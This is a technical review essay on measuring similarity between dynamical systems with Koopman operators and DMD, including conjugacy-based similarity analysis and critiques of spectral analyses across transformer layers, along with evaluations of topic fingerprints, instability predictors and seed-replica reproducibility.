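
### Searching over relabellings

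Godara and colleagues propose a different method, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which searches over relabellings of states and derives the alignment matrix from each one:

1. Choose a dictionary for each system and fit the Koopman matrices F and G. The dictionaries can differ in type and size.
2. Choose a family of invertible maps h_θ, where θ stands for one or more adjustable parameters.
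3. For a given θ, evaluate the first dictionary at sample states xᵢ and the second at h_θ(xᵢ). Find by least squares the matrix P_θ that best predicts the second set of values from the first.
4. Compute the mismatch ‖P_θF − GP_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖.
5. Repeat for a coarse grid of θ values, refine the search around the best ones, and report the smallest mismatch along with the θ that produced it.

Step 3 ensures that every alignment comes from an actual relabelling. As the number of samples grows, P_θ approaches the projection of the composition operator onto the chosen dictionaries, just as the matrix in extended DMD approaches a projection of the Koopman operator.

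For A₂ and A₁, take the family h_c(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + cx₂, x₂) and use the coordinates as observables. P_c is then (1, c; 0, 1), and the mismatch works out as

|5 − 0.4c| / √(2 + c²).

It is 3.54 at c = 0, where h has no effect, and zero at c = 12.5. CSA therefore identifies the pair as conjugate and returns the change of coordinates that proves it. A DSA or spectral distance provides no such map to check.

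### The tests of CSA

The first experiments use ten logistic maps, x → kx(1 − x), with k evenly spaced from 2 to 4. At k = 2 the map settles to a fixed point, and at k = 4 it is chaotic. Godara and colleagues fitted each map with extended DMD and computed the distances between all the maps using the same coordinates and dictionary. They then changed the coordinates or the dictionary on one side of every comparison and checked whether the pattern of distances persisted.

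The change of coordinates was x + θ sin(πx), which bends the interval but is invertible for θ below about 0.32. Both sides of the comparison used the same dictionary of sines and cosines. As θ rose from 0 to 0.30, the correlation between the new and original DSA distances fell below 0.5, while the correlation for CSA stayed close to 1. CSA also recovered the correct θ on average.

They next kept the maps unchanged but represented one side with sines and cosines and the other with Legendre polynomials, using 25 functions each. The correlation with the original distances was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA. The correct relabelling is the identity, so CSA's advantage comes from translating between the two dictionaries, which it is given, while DSA uses only two arrays of numbers. An analyst who chooses dictionaries explicitly would normally use the same one for both networks, which avoids this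 problem.

Godara and colleagues also tested delay embedding, where each recording determines its own dictionary. They used maps that multiply the distance to the midpoint of the interval by 0.5 or 0.8 at each step, and paired each map with a copy in wavy coordinates. For each system, they simulated 50 trajectories of 150 steps and fitted matrices of rank 20 using 100 delays. As they varied the number and strength of the waves, the CSA distance between a map and its copy never exceeded about 0.08, while the DSA distance, divided by the square root of the rank, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. Changing the rank from 5 to 99 barely affected the CSA result.

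These delay-based results are weaker evidence against orthogonal alignment than they seem. A recording of the plain map contains only a constant and one decaying component, so its matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.8 (or 0.5), and the rest are zero. The wavy coordinates add further decay rates, beginning with 0.8³, or about 0.51. Because the two matrices have different eigenvalues, no invertible alignment could bring the distance to zero. CSA can handle this difference because P need not be invertible. Eigenvalue matching would have failed here, as DSA did.

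The version of DSA in this test also differs from the original. The fitting procedure that Godara and colleagues describe projects the data onto the leading directions but doesn't whiten them (rescale them to equal size along each direction). Whitening wouldn't remove the extra eigenvalues, but it could change the DSA distances.

They report delay-based distances only between each map and its own copy, so a measure that always returned zero would do perfectly on that test. The logistic experiments are better evidence that CSA can tell systems apart, because there it also had to preserve distances between different maps.

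### How much depends on the chosen family

In every experiment, CSA searched a family of maps that contained the true relabelling. Godara and colleagues did this deliberately, to isolate the question of which alignments a method should allow, and they leave open what happens when the family lacks the true relabelling. All the systems were one-dimensional. A recurrent network with 100 units would need a family of invertible maps in 100 dimensions. They suggest using invertible neural networks for this but haven't tried it, and the search could easily miss a good map.

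Whether two systems count as the same also depends on the family. Like the maps in the x|x| example, the contractions at rates 0.5 and 0.8 are conjugate under a continuous relabelling but not under a smooth one, which CSA's family requires. Four of the ten logistic maps, those with k strictly between 2 and 3, are also topologically but not smoothly conjugate to one another. Godara and colleagues define conjugacy topologically, but their tests treat these maps as different.

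Searching a large family of smooth functions may still miss some topological conjugacies. Skufca and Bollt (2006) prove in *Mostly Conjugate* that some conjugacies are strictly increasing functions whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. They also note that there is generally no easy way to tell whether two systems are conjugate.

A family can be too generous as well. Take x → 0.5x and y → 0.8y on the whole line, with the observables 1 and the coordinate, and let CSA search over all the rescalings h(x) = ax. P is diagonal with entries 1 and a, and the mismatch is

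0.3a / √(1 + a²).

The score is 0.21 at a = 1 and 0.003 at a = 0.01, and it approaches zero as a shrinks. All these maps are invertible, but none is a conjugacy. The score falls because the constant observable always matches and comes to dominate P. An analyst can prevent this by leaving out the constant observable or by limiting how far h may compress the states. In the published tests, the maps had to send the interval onto itself, which ruled out shrinking it as a whole.

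If the rules of both systems are known, we can check equivalence more directly by comparing h(f(x)) with g(h(x)), without fitting an operator. An artificial network can be run from any state, so we can make this comparison at as many states as we like. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) takes this approach with DFORM, a method that trains a smooth invertible map to reduce the mismatch between one model's transformed vector field and the other's. CSA's delay-based version also needs the rules, to compute delayed values from arbitrary starting states. *On Matching, and Even Rectifying, Dynamical Systems through Koopman Operator Eigenfunctions* builds h from matched eigenfunctions instead of choosing a family of maps, but this requires accurate eigenfunctions.

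### What a DSA score still supports

As of October 2026, Ostrow, Eisen and Kozachkov do not appear to have published a direct reply, but they had already conceded part of the point in *DSA*, their software documentation. There they recommend comparing eigenvalues with a Wasserstein distance if one only cares about topological conjugacy, and explain that the orthogonal search also compares transients. This advice fits poorly with the original paper's claim that DSA measures how far two systems are from being conjugate. Matching eigenvalues doesn't establish conjugacy either.

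The orthogonal search is still worth keeping for other purposes. The distance it gives satisfies the triangle inequality, which matters for clustering networks by distance. Huang and colleagues add that only orthogonal changes of coordinates preserve their measure of how easily inputs can move a system's state. A stretched copy of a network may be conjugate to the original and still need much stronger inputs to reach the corresponding states.

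Several studies use DSA as a graded measure. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* averages the DSA distance over all pairs of networks to measure how varied their solutions are. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, which evaluates models of neural activity against simulated systems with known dynamics, emphasises relative distances because scores often don't cover the full range from 0 to π/2. Neither use depends on a zero score meaning conjugacy. But the toolkit also uses DSA to check that features such as fixed points correspond one to one, which the score can't show.

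By contrast, *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* takes a lower score to mean that two systems are closer to being topologically conjugate. It divides the DSA distance by the sum of the two matrices' norms, so the score lies between 0 and 1. A₁ and A₂ would score 0.78 on this scale, even though they are conjugate.

If two architectures are further apart under DSA than seed replicas of either one are from each other, the spectral distance can help locate the difference. If the spectral distance is small while the DSA distance is large, the networks have similar decay rates and frequencies, and the difference may lie in how they amplify disturbances or in which states the recordings covered. Perturbing both networks directly and measuring how much the disturbances grow would distinguish between these two explanations.

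## What does a linear operator fitted across transformer layers capture?

A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step, whereas a transformer applies each layer only once. Several groups have nonetheless fitted linear operators to hidden states as they pass through a transformer's layers. The meaning of these operators' eigenvalues and modes depends on how a step is defined.

In a transformer, every token (a word or part of a word) has a hidden vector. Each layer adds something to this vector instead of replacing it, so if hₖ is the vector that enters layer k,

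hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + fₖ(hₖ).

The running total is called the residual stream. The addition fₖ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and from a small feedforward network.

### Depth as time

Reading the equation as one step of a dynamical system, with k as time, is a modelling choice, since the layers have separate weights and one token's vector isn't the complete state. There are also few steps. In a 36-layer network, a component with eigenvalue 0.99 still has 70 per cent of its original size at the end, and a rotation of less than 10 degrees per layer never completes a cycle.

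The trajectory also ends at the last layer and need not settle or repeat before then, so the fitted eigenvalues depend heavily on the dictionary, as they do for a short segment of a training run.

Even the definition of conjugacy needs care. Take two networks of equal depth and width, with layers Fₖ and Gₖ, and suppose that every layer is invertible. Choose any relabelling H₀ of the input vectors and define the later ones by

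Hₖ₊₁(x) = Gₖ(Hₖ(Fₖ⁻¹(x))).

These relabellings turn every trajectory of one network into a trajectory of the other, whatever the two networks compute. Conjugacy across depth is therefore informative only if the same relabelling must work at every layer. The residual stream is some reason to require this, because every layer adds to the same vector in the same coordinates.

### Three ways to pair the snapshots

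An analyst can fit one matrix to the pairs (hₖ, hₖ₊₁) pooled from all layers, or fit a separate matrix to each layer using many inputs. The analyst can also stay at one layer and fit a matrix that maps each token's vector to the next token's.

Pooling transitions from different layers into one fit can give an eigenvalue that belongs to no layer. Suppose a one-dimensional state starts at 1, odd layers double it and even layers halve it. The state alternates between 1 and 2, but the pooled least-squares slope is 0.8, which implies steady decay.

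Separate fits recover 2 and 0.5 correctly, but in two or more dimensions, the eigenvalues of each layer don't determine the effect of applying the layers in sequence. The matrices (0.5, 2; 0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0; 2, 0.5) both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, but applying one after the other multiplies some vectors by about 4.5.

A single operator is easier to justify along the token sequence than across layers, because the same weights act at every position. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) cites two earlier examples of this approach. Kayal and Tsatsaronis (2019) used it to build sentence embeddings, and Akrout (2023) used DMD to detect drift and hallucination in generated text. But each new token is an input to the system, and the next vector depends, through attention, on all the earlier ones, so the latest vector is again only part of the state.

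### One matrix for every layer

Kayal and Dashti pooled the layers. They studied seven base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects ranging from law to college chemistry. For each subject, Kayal and Dashti fitted one rank-100 matrix using 100 prompts.

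Their most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers and hidden vectors of 2,048 numbers. Each subject gives 3,600 pairs, so a perfect fit is not automatic. For every transition they predicted the next state from the true previous one, then divided the length of the error by the length of the true next state. This relative error averaged 0.184 over all subjects and layers. They define variance explained as one minus the squared relative error:

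| Transition in Qwen2.5-3B | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 1st (from the token embedding) | −0.04 |
| 2nd | 0.35 |
| 3rd | 0.48 |
| 4th to 33rd | about 0.99 |
| 36th (final layer) | 0.73 |

The other six models had a similar profile. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the computation is nearly linear in the interior layers and strongly nonlinear at both ends of the network.

The evidence for nonlinearity at the ends is weak, because thirty interior transitions dominate the pooled fit. A first layer that was perfectly linear but had a different matrix would also fit badly. In the example of doubling and halving, every layer is linear, yet the pooled slope misses each next state by 60 per cent. Fitting the first transition separately would distinguish these two explanations. Kayal and Dashti propose separate operators for blocks of layers as an extension. The next section directly measures the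 error that pooling introduces.

The interior result has a different problem because consecutive hidden states are already so similar that predicting no change also works well. On five subjects, Kayal and Dashti found a relative error of 0.245 for this identity baseline and 0.190 for DMD. The fitted matrix therefore had about 22 per cent less error than copying the previous state.

The baseline isn't broken down by layer, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the interior layers or from a few transitions with large changes. Some of the improvement may also reflect a general change in vector length. If every layer made the hidden vector 10 per cent longer, copying the previous layer's vector would give an error of about 9 per cent, and a single multiplier of 1.1 would remove it. Comparing DMD with the best single multiplier would show how much of the improvement depends on direction.

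A variance explained of 0.99 also means less than it would in an ordinary regression, because this measure compares the error with the whole length of the vector, not with its variation around the mean. For example, if every hidden state is (10, 1) or (10, −1) with equal probability, always predicting the mean, (10, 0), gives a relative error of about 0.10 and a "variance explained" of 0.99, although it explains none of the variation.

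A stricter test divides the error by the size of the layer's update to the residual stream. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) did this for LLaMA-2-7B after centring and whitening the data. The ratio averaged 0.45 in the early layers, 0.58 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late layers, even though each layer had its own matrix. They caution that the ratio can be large because an update is tiny. Whitening also gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones, so these values aren't directly comparable with Kayal and Dashti's. Still, the results suggest that a linear map can predict the next state well while missing much of what the layer contributes.

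Kayal and Dashti also argue for linearity by comparing the linear fit with kernel DMD. With a Gaussian kernel, the best error was 0.64, far worse than the linear fit. But copying the previous state also gives a far lower error than 0.64, and some kernel settings gave errors above 5, when predicting a vector of zeros would give 1. Those settings evidently suit the data badly, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the layers are linear. A fairer test would use a dictionary containing the original coordinates and some nonlinear functions, because its unregularised least-squares fit could not be worse than the linear one on the same data.

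### What the topic fingerprints compare

Kayal and Dashti's main use of the fitted matrices is to compare topics. For each subject, they take the 50 modes that contribute most to reconstructing the hidden states and call the subspace that these modes span a "spectral fingerprint". The distance between two fingerprints comes from the principal angles θᵢ between the subspaces, which measure how far one must tilt to coincide with the other:

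d = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₅₀²).

MMLU groups its subjects into four broad categories. In Qwen2.5-3B, the nearest fingerprint came from the same category for 72 per cent of subjects, compared with 24 per cent by chance. For 75 per cent of subjects, at least one of the three nearest fingerprints belonged to one of the three subjects whose names a separate language model judged most similar, compared with 16 per cent by chance.

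The fingerprints are also reproducible. Kayal and Dashti split each subject's prompts in half and computed a fingerprint from each half. For about 97 per cent of the 57 subjects, the closest match to one half's fingerprint was the other half's. Across the seven models, this figure ranged from 93 to 100 per cent, and the share of subjects with a neighbour in the same category ranged from 63 to 74 per cent.

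Less obviously, econometrics, computer security and college computer science all had machine learning among their three nearest subjects. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model may apply a shared form of quantitative reasoning to these subjects. However, their measure of meaning used only the subjects' names, and the questions may also share vocabulary and notation. Comparing embeddings of the questions would test this.

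The network's layers are the same for every topic, so if the state included all the tokens, each layer would have one Koopman operator that applied equally to law and chemistry. The 57 fitted matrices differ because the prompts put the hidden states in different regions of the state space. Those regions might engage different nonlinear parts of the network, which would be a real difference in processing, but the fingerprints could differ even without it.

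Suppose every layer of a network multiplies every hidden vector by 1.05, biology prompts start in the plane of the first two coordinates, and law prompts start in the plane of the next two. The two topics' two-mode fingerprints are then as far apart as possible, even though the layers scale both topics' vectors identically. The distance between fingerprints also doesn't depend on the eigenvalues. If two topics occupy the same plane, but one has eigenvalues 1.1 and 0.9 along the two axes and the other has 0.9 and 1.1, the distance is zero even though the layers amplify a different axis for each topic.

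Kayal and Dashti's results suggest that the operator captures the subspace the hidden states occupy. They varied the number of modes from 1 to 100, the full rank of the fit, and the category score was 72 per cent at both 50 and 100. With all 100 modes, the eigendecomposition has no effect on the fingerprint. DMD computes each mode as YVΣ⁻¹w, where w is an eigenvector of the reduced matrix. A full set of independent eigenvectors spans all 100 reduced coordinates, so the modes span the same space as the columns of YVΣ⁻¹, whatever the eigenvectors are. These columns combine next-layer states using the 100 strongest patterns in the previous-layer states. Since consecutive states are similar, this space is probably close to the one the hidden states occupy.

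Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they didn't compare the fingerprints with a topic's average hidden state or the principal subspace of its states, and that either of those might recover the same categories. Until someone makes that comparison, the fingerprints are good evidence that the model represents topics in different, reproducible subspaces, but not that it processes them with different dynamics.

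They also can't be used to match one model with another. Principal angles require both subspaces to lie in the same vector space, but each model has its own hidden coordinates and often a different number of them. Kayal and Dashti say they don't test whether two models assign similar subspaces to the same topic. They found that how well the method works is consistent across models.

### Replacing layers with a linear map

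If a linear map describes a group of layers well, it should be able to replace those layers in the network. Replacing them is a more demanding test than measuring prediction error, because a small error in the hidden state can change the output a lot.

*Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (Aswani, Jabari and Shafique, 2026) uses DMD to replace a nonlinear layer of a simple feedforward network with a finite linear operator. *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* (Aswani and Jabari, 2026) learns the observables with an autoencoder that models how representations change from layer to layer. According to Kayal and Dashti, Aswani and Jabari have since applied DMD along the depth of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They wanted to find out whether a low-rank linear operator can approximate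 successive nonlinear blocks, which would allow the blocks to be pruned.

*ReplaceMe* does something similar for large language models without mentioning time. It uses a small calibration dataset to estimate one linear transformation to replace several transformer blocks, then merges it into the remaining blocks. The pruned models still perform well when the compression is modest.

Successfully replacing a block of layers with a linear map doesn't validate the eigenvalues of a pooled operator, because a map fitted from the start of a block to its end can be accurate even when no single matrix describes the steps in between. In the example of doubling and halving, two successive layers together leave the state unchanged, so multiplication by 1 replaces them perfectly, whereas applying the pooled slope of 0.8 twice multiplies the state by 0.64. Replacement also needs its own identity baseline,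 which is deleting the block. Kayal and Dashti cite two 2025 studies in which language models lost little performance when researchers removed many of their layers.

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) fits one linear map to the steps across depth, separately for the token that collects information for classification, for extra "register" tokens, and for the image patches. It averages the vectors within each group and scales each average to length 1. The scaling prevents large late-layer vectors from dominating the fit, but it also changes the eigenvalues. If every layer multiplied a vector by 1.05, the scaled vector would never change, and DMD would return an eigenvalue of 1 instead of 1.05.

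### Predicting whether training will fail

Kim and colleagues fit a separate matrix to each layer, which avoids the pooling problem. They want to predict before training whether a transformer will diverge, which they define as its loss exceeding 50 or its gradient norm exceeding 500. They run one batch of inputs through the untrained network and fit DMD to each layer, with each input supplying one snapshot pair. They then discard eigenvalues with large residuals and compute the "near-unit mass", the fraction of eigenvalues with modulus between 0.90 and 1.05.

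Their reasoning is that a layer with many eigenvalues near the unit circle does little to damp disturbances, which may then persist through the network and destabilise training at high learning rates. This holds most clearly if the fitted matrix is close to normal. They compared five kinds of normalisation, which keeps activations at a controlled scale, with no normalisation at all:

| Normalisation | Runs | Diverged | Near-unit mass | Share with modulus above 1.05 |
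|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 25 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Post-LN | 69 | 0% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| RMSNorm | 12 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| DeepNorm | 12 | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| SubLN | 12 | 0% | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| None | 84 | 96.4% | 0.80 | 0.19 |

Kim and colleagues report that near-unit mass predicts divergence with an AUROC of 0.995, which is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging run scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one. The best gradient-based predictor, a count of loss spikes over the first 500 steps, reached 0.758.

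The high score may have a simpler explanation. In the table, all 81 runs that diverged lacked normalisation, and only three other runs lacked it. A predictor that checked only whether the network had normalisation layers would have an AUROC of 0.989, inside the 95 per cent interval of 0.986 to 1.000 that Kim and colleagues give for near-unit mass. To show that the spectrum adds information, one would have to use it to predict which runs diverge among networks with the same normalisation.

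The table also shows that an eigenvalue outside the unit circle doesn't imply unstable training. With DeepNorm, all the eigenvalues were outside it, and no run diverged. Kim and colleagues give several possible reasons, but one of them, that whitening changes the eigenvalues' magnitudes, can't be right. They multiply both sides of each snapshot pair by the same whitening matrix. As Kayal and Dashti note for their own fit, this is only a change of basis, so it doesn't change the eigenvalues. A more basic reason is that the eigenvalues describe a different dynamical system from training. They describe how hidden vectors change from layer to layer, while divergence happens to the weights from one update to the next.

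Kim and colleagues found better evidence that the spectrum matters by adding a penalty to the training loss that discourages eigenvalues outside the unit circle and steers the near-unit mass towards a moderate target. In networks without normalisation, at high learning rates, the penalty reduced divergence from 16 of 24 runs to 3. The best of the other penalties that used the same compute left 11 runs diverging. In Pre-LN language models trained on ordinary text, the spectral penalty reduced divergence from 11 of 72 runs to 3, across three model sizes combined. Normalisation can't explain these differences, because it was the same with and without the penalty. But changing a network's spectrum also changes its weights and activations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the eigenvalues as the cause.

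These results don't test whether two networks are equivalent. Pre-LN and RMSNorm have nearly identical values in the table, but the fraction of eigenvalues in a ring doesn't measure their angles, their eigenvectors or the order in which the layers act.

### Spectra along a chain of reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReLaX*, fit their operator along the generated text instead. They use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, with an automatic check that rewards correct answers. Such training tends to make a model's output predictable too early, after which the model stops finding better solutions. The usual remedy is to keep the choice of tokens varied, but Zhang and colleagues try to keep the hidden states varied.

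They record the last layer's hidden vector at each token of a response and pass it through a small learned dictionary, a linear layer followed by a sigmoid. They train this dictionary to give small DMD residuals on responses from the initial model, then freeze it. For each later response, they fit an operator and compute the variance of its eigenvalues' moduli, which they call dynamic spectral dispersion. The training objective favours high dispersion only in responses that score above average for their question. When the dispersion exceeds a threshold, a second term pulls the model back towards its initial version.

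Under the standard training method, dispersion and token variety fell sharply within 50 steps. With the new terms, average accuracy on seven image-and-text benchmarks ended 8.3 points above the base model at 3 billion parameters and 5.3 points above it at 7 billion. Much of that gain could come from reinforcement learning itself. The larger model averaged 53.2, compared with 52.5 for the best earlier model of its size. On text-only mathematics, the method also beat the standard one for all three base models tested.

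Dispersion is a crude summary of dynamics, however, because it ignores the eigenvalues' angles. The counter described earlier has a dispersion of zero, because its eigenvalues are the seven seventh roots of unity, which all have modulus 1. A system that never changes also has a dispersion of zero, because all its eigenvalues equal 1. A system that keeps half of its observables constant and sets the other half to zero in the first step has a dispersion of 0.25, the highest possible for moduli between 0 and 1, although it doesn't change after that step.

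Response length can also change the variance, whatever the model is doing. If a response has fewer snapshot pairs than the dictionary has observables, the standard DMD solution fills the rest of the spectrum with zeros. Better benchmark scores show that the penalty is useful in training, but not that it works by making the model's reasoning more flexible. Testing that would require comparing responses of equal length and checking whether those with higher dispersion explore more distinct approaches to a problem.

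## Is a transformer's spectrum reproducible, and does it reveal mechanism?

Fitting a separate matrix to each layer avoids the averaging problem of a pooled fit, but the eigenvalues can help compare networks only if a second analysis reproduces them. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) tested whether the eigenvalues of pretrained language models are reproducible, and whether the modes identify the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour.

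Dhor and Chen propose Koopman eigenvalues as a more stable alternative to the features learned by sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite each hidden vector as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Training a second autoencoder on the same language model from a different seed often gives a different list. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports counterparts for 91.8 per cent of the features when the list had 512 entries, but only 54.5 per cent when it had 32,768. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot.

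Their preprint came out in August 2026, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a replication or criticism of it. Kayal and Dashti pool the layers and don't compare seed replicas, so their study doesn't test these results.

### Attention as an input

Within a layer, attention acts first and a feedforward network second. If uₖ is what attention adds to a token's hidden vector hₖ, and mₖ is the feedforward computation, the vector that leaves the layer is

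hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + uₖ + mₖ(hₖ + uₖ).

Because uₖ draws on other tokens, Dhor and Chen treat it as an external input, as in DMD with control. For each layer they fit

Ψ(hₖ₊₁) ≈ AₖΨ(hₖ) + Bₖuₖ,

where Ψ is the dictionary, and the layer's spectrum is the list of eigenvalues of Aₖ. Their main dictionary usually has 32 observables. Some are leading principal directions, the orthogonal directions along which the hidden vectors vary most, and the rest are random Fourier features, which are sinusoids of random weighted sums of the coordinates. They applied the method to GPT-2 small (12 layers), Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Qwen3-8B-Base (36 layers), using text from Wikipedia.

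Calling attention an external input is a simplification, because attention's output also depends on the token's own vector. If we add independent noise to the input u = 0.4x in the earlier system x → 0.5x + u, a fit that includes u can recover 0.5. If we first remove from u the part that x predicts and use only the remainder as the input, the fit returns 0.9, because the coefficient on x then includes x's effect through u. For least squares, this gives the same A as leaving out the input.

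Dhor and Chen tried both methods and compared the difference between the resulting spectra with a noise floor, the distance between spectra from two separate halves of the same data. Switching methods moved the spectrum by 6.8 times the floor in GPT-2 small, 9.1 times in Gemma-2-2B and 5.2 times in Qwen3-8B-Base. Two analysts could therefore report clearly different eigenvalues for the same layer, even with the same data and dictionary. The token's own observables explain only 8 to 22 per cent of the variance in the attention output, but in the most predictable direction the correlation reaches 0.82 to 0.96. Dhor and Chen use the first method for their main results and call the choice between methods "the sharpest open modelling question in the framework".

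### What the identifiability theorem guarantees

The central theorem concerns a fixed dictionary of N observables and M samples from one layer. It assumes that:

- the dictionary is closed under the layer's computation, whatever attention adds;
- the attention outputs vary in every direction and are uncorrelated with the observables;
- extreme values are rare;
- A is diagonalisable, with a minimum gap between its eigenvalues.

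With enough samples, and after the best one-to-one matching, the largest error in any eigenvalue is then at most

C κ √((N + log(1/δ)) / M)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C depends on the size of A and on how close the observables are to being redundant. The number κ is the condition number of the eigenvectors, which is 1 if they are orthogonal and grows as they become more nearly parallel.

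The proof has three steps. First, the averages used in the regression approach their true values with an error proportional to 1/√M. Second, the fitted matrix's error shrinks at the same rate, as long as the regression is well conditioned. Third, by the Bauer–Fike theorem, if the matrix is off by ε, every fitted eigenvalue is within κε of a true one. Dhor and Chen also prove that no other estimator can improve on the 1/√M rate.

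The theorem is hard to apply because it requires a minimum gap between eigenvalues. The smallest gap in GPT-2 small is about 0.003, so the theorem would require about 6 × 10¹⁶ samples. A second version has no gap requirement but has an extra factor of 2N − 1 in the bound, and it would require about ten million samples. Both sample counts are rough because they depend on an unknown constant. The largest GPT-2 experiment used about 400,000 samples.

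The first assumption matters most, and real dictionaries don't satisfy it. When observables are missing, the fit still converges at the same rate, but to a matrix whose eigenvalues need not belong to the Koopman operator. Dhor and Chen acknowledge that more data doesn't reduce this bias.

Suppose we fit the polynomial map with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81 using only x₁ and x₂. In the recorded states, x₁ is spread symmetrically around zero, and x₂ equals x₁² plus independent noise whose variance is half the average of x₁⁴. As the data accumulate, the second fitted eigenvalue converges to 0.707, which isn't an eigenvalue of the map. Two halves of a large dataset would therefore give almost exactly the same wrong value.

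The theorem also covers only analyses that use the same dictionary of observables, up to a change of basis. The spectrum depends on both the model and the dictionary, although Dhor and Chen describe it as intrinsic to the model.

### How quickly the spectra converge

Nobody knows the true eigenvalues of a language model's layers, so Dhor and Chen measured how the distance between split halves falls as M grows. The halves came from separate documents so that no single text could make them look alike. The theorem predicts that the distance is proportional to M^−0.5. The table gives the fitted exponents for a middle layer of each network and for a control dictionary of 32 random directions.

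| Model | Main dictionary | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 | −0.290 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 | −0.240 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 | −0.406 |

Halving the distance takes four times as much data at a power of −0.5, but about eleven times as much at −0.286. Only Qwen3-8B-Base agreed with the prediction, and only for the largest error among the matched eigenvalues, which is the quantity in the theorem. The median error fell with a power of −0.338 and the mean with −0.375, so typical eigenvalues converged more slowly.

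Dhor and Chen looked for the cause of the slow convergence in the other two models. They ruled out using the maximum as the summary, correlation between samples from one document, and extreme values in the data. The remaining explanation is that there are too few samples for the predicted rate to appear, but the evidence for this is mixed. In GPT-2 small, the power was close to −0.5 with only eight observables and weakened to −0.239 with 128, which supports the explanation. But across 300 fits to different ranges of M, the correlation between the power and the sample size relative to the theorem's threshold was only −0.28, and two series from Qwen3-8B-Base showed the opposite trend.

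The spectra computed from random directions also converged, and in GPT-2 small they did so at the same rate as the main dictionary's. We should expect this, because a well-conditioned regression on a fixed set of variables converges as data accumulate, whether or not the variables suit the system. Convergence therefore shows that a spectrum is reproducible under a given procedure, but its eigenvalues may still not describe the network.

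### An eigenvalue with a known counterpart

One check compares an eigenvalue with an independent measurement. Hidden vectors get longer as they pass through the layers. Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the vector's length to the dictionary and compared the largest eigenvalue with the measured growth per layer.

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Growth per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.137 | 1.111 |
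| Gemma-2-2B | 1.107 | 1.077 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.291 | 1.326 |

The two columns agree to within 3 per cent. But a value of 1 means no growth, so it is fairer to compare the amounts above 1, which differ by 23, 39 and 11 per cent.

The logarithm is also an odd choice of observable for this purpose. If a vector's length is multiplied by 1.1 at every layer, the logarithm of its length increases by a constant, so the logarithm and the constant function form a Jordan block with eigenvalue 1 rather than 1.1. A uniform stretching would appear in the principal directions, which the dictionary already contained. The match is reasonable evidence that the fit captures the overall growth, but we would need the largest eigenvalue from a fit without the logarithm to know whether including it made any difference.

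### Layers do not share a spectrum

Dhor and Chen also measured how much the spectrum changes from one layer to the next. The median distance between neighbouring layers was 3.2 times the noise floor in GPT-2 small, 12.0 times in Gemma-2-2B and 6.1 times in Qwen3-8B-Base. They then fitted one matrix to all the layers together and compared its predictions on new data with those of the separate fits:

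| Model | Relative error, separate fits | Relative error, pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.263 | 0.433 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.326 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.244 | 0.291 |

The pooled fit's error was 65, 28 and 19 per cent larger. Dhor and Chen report 39, 22 and 16 per cent because they divide the difference by the pooled error. These errors are for the observables in their dictionary, so the figures don't transfer directly to the hidden states that Kayal and Dashti predicted with a pooled matrix, but they do support the suspicion that such a matrix averages over layers that behave differently.

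This finding casts doubt on another of the preprint's theorems, under which a small change δ to the observables at some layer has the effect Aᵏδ after k layers, which splits into independent terms, one per eigenvalue. But if each layer has its own matrix, the effect is a product of different matrices applied to δ. Their eigenvectors generally differ, so a change that starts in one mode spreads into others. Dhor and Chen say they haven't tested the formula against real interventions.

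### The seed-replica test

Dhor and Chen proposed comparing models by counting two spectra as different if the distance between them exceeds the noise floor. They applied this criterion to the three models above and to three versions of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, that differ only in their random initialisation. If the criterion identified differences in how models compute, it would ideally treat the spectra of these three versions as the same.

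The six networks form 12 pairs from different model families and three pairs of seed replicas. Comparing each pair at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers gives 36 cross-family comparisons and nine replica comparisons. By the criterion, the spectra differed in all 45, and even the closest replicas were 4.64 times the noise floor apart. The criterion was therefore wrong on all nine replica comparisons, so its 36 correct cross-family results don't show that it works.

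Dhor and Chen explain that the noise floor measures only sampling error with a fixed dictionary. Each network has its own dictionary, built from its own principal directions and only approximately closed, so the two fits have different biases that more data won't remove. This explanation is plausible, but the test can't rule out that the replicas' layers behave differently. Fitting one network with two dictionaries would help, because any distance between the resulting spectra would come from the dictionaries alone.

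The criterion would be too strict even without this bias. The noise floor falls towards zero as data accumulate, so with enough samples any two networks whose spectra aren't exactly equal will count as different. If the floor falls at the predicted rate, then with four times as much data the distance between the closest replicas would be about nine times the floor.

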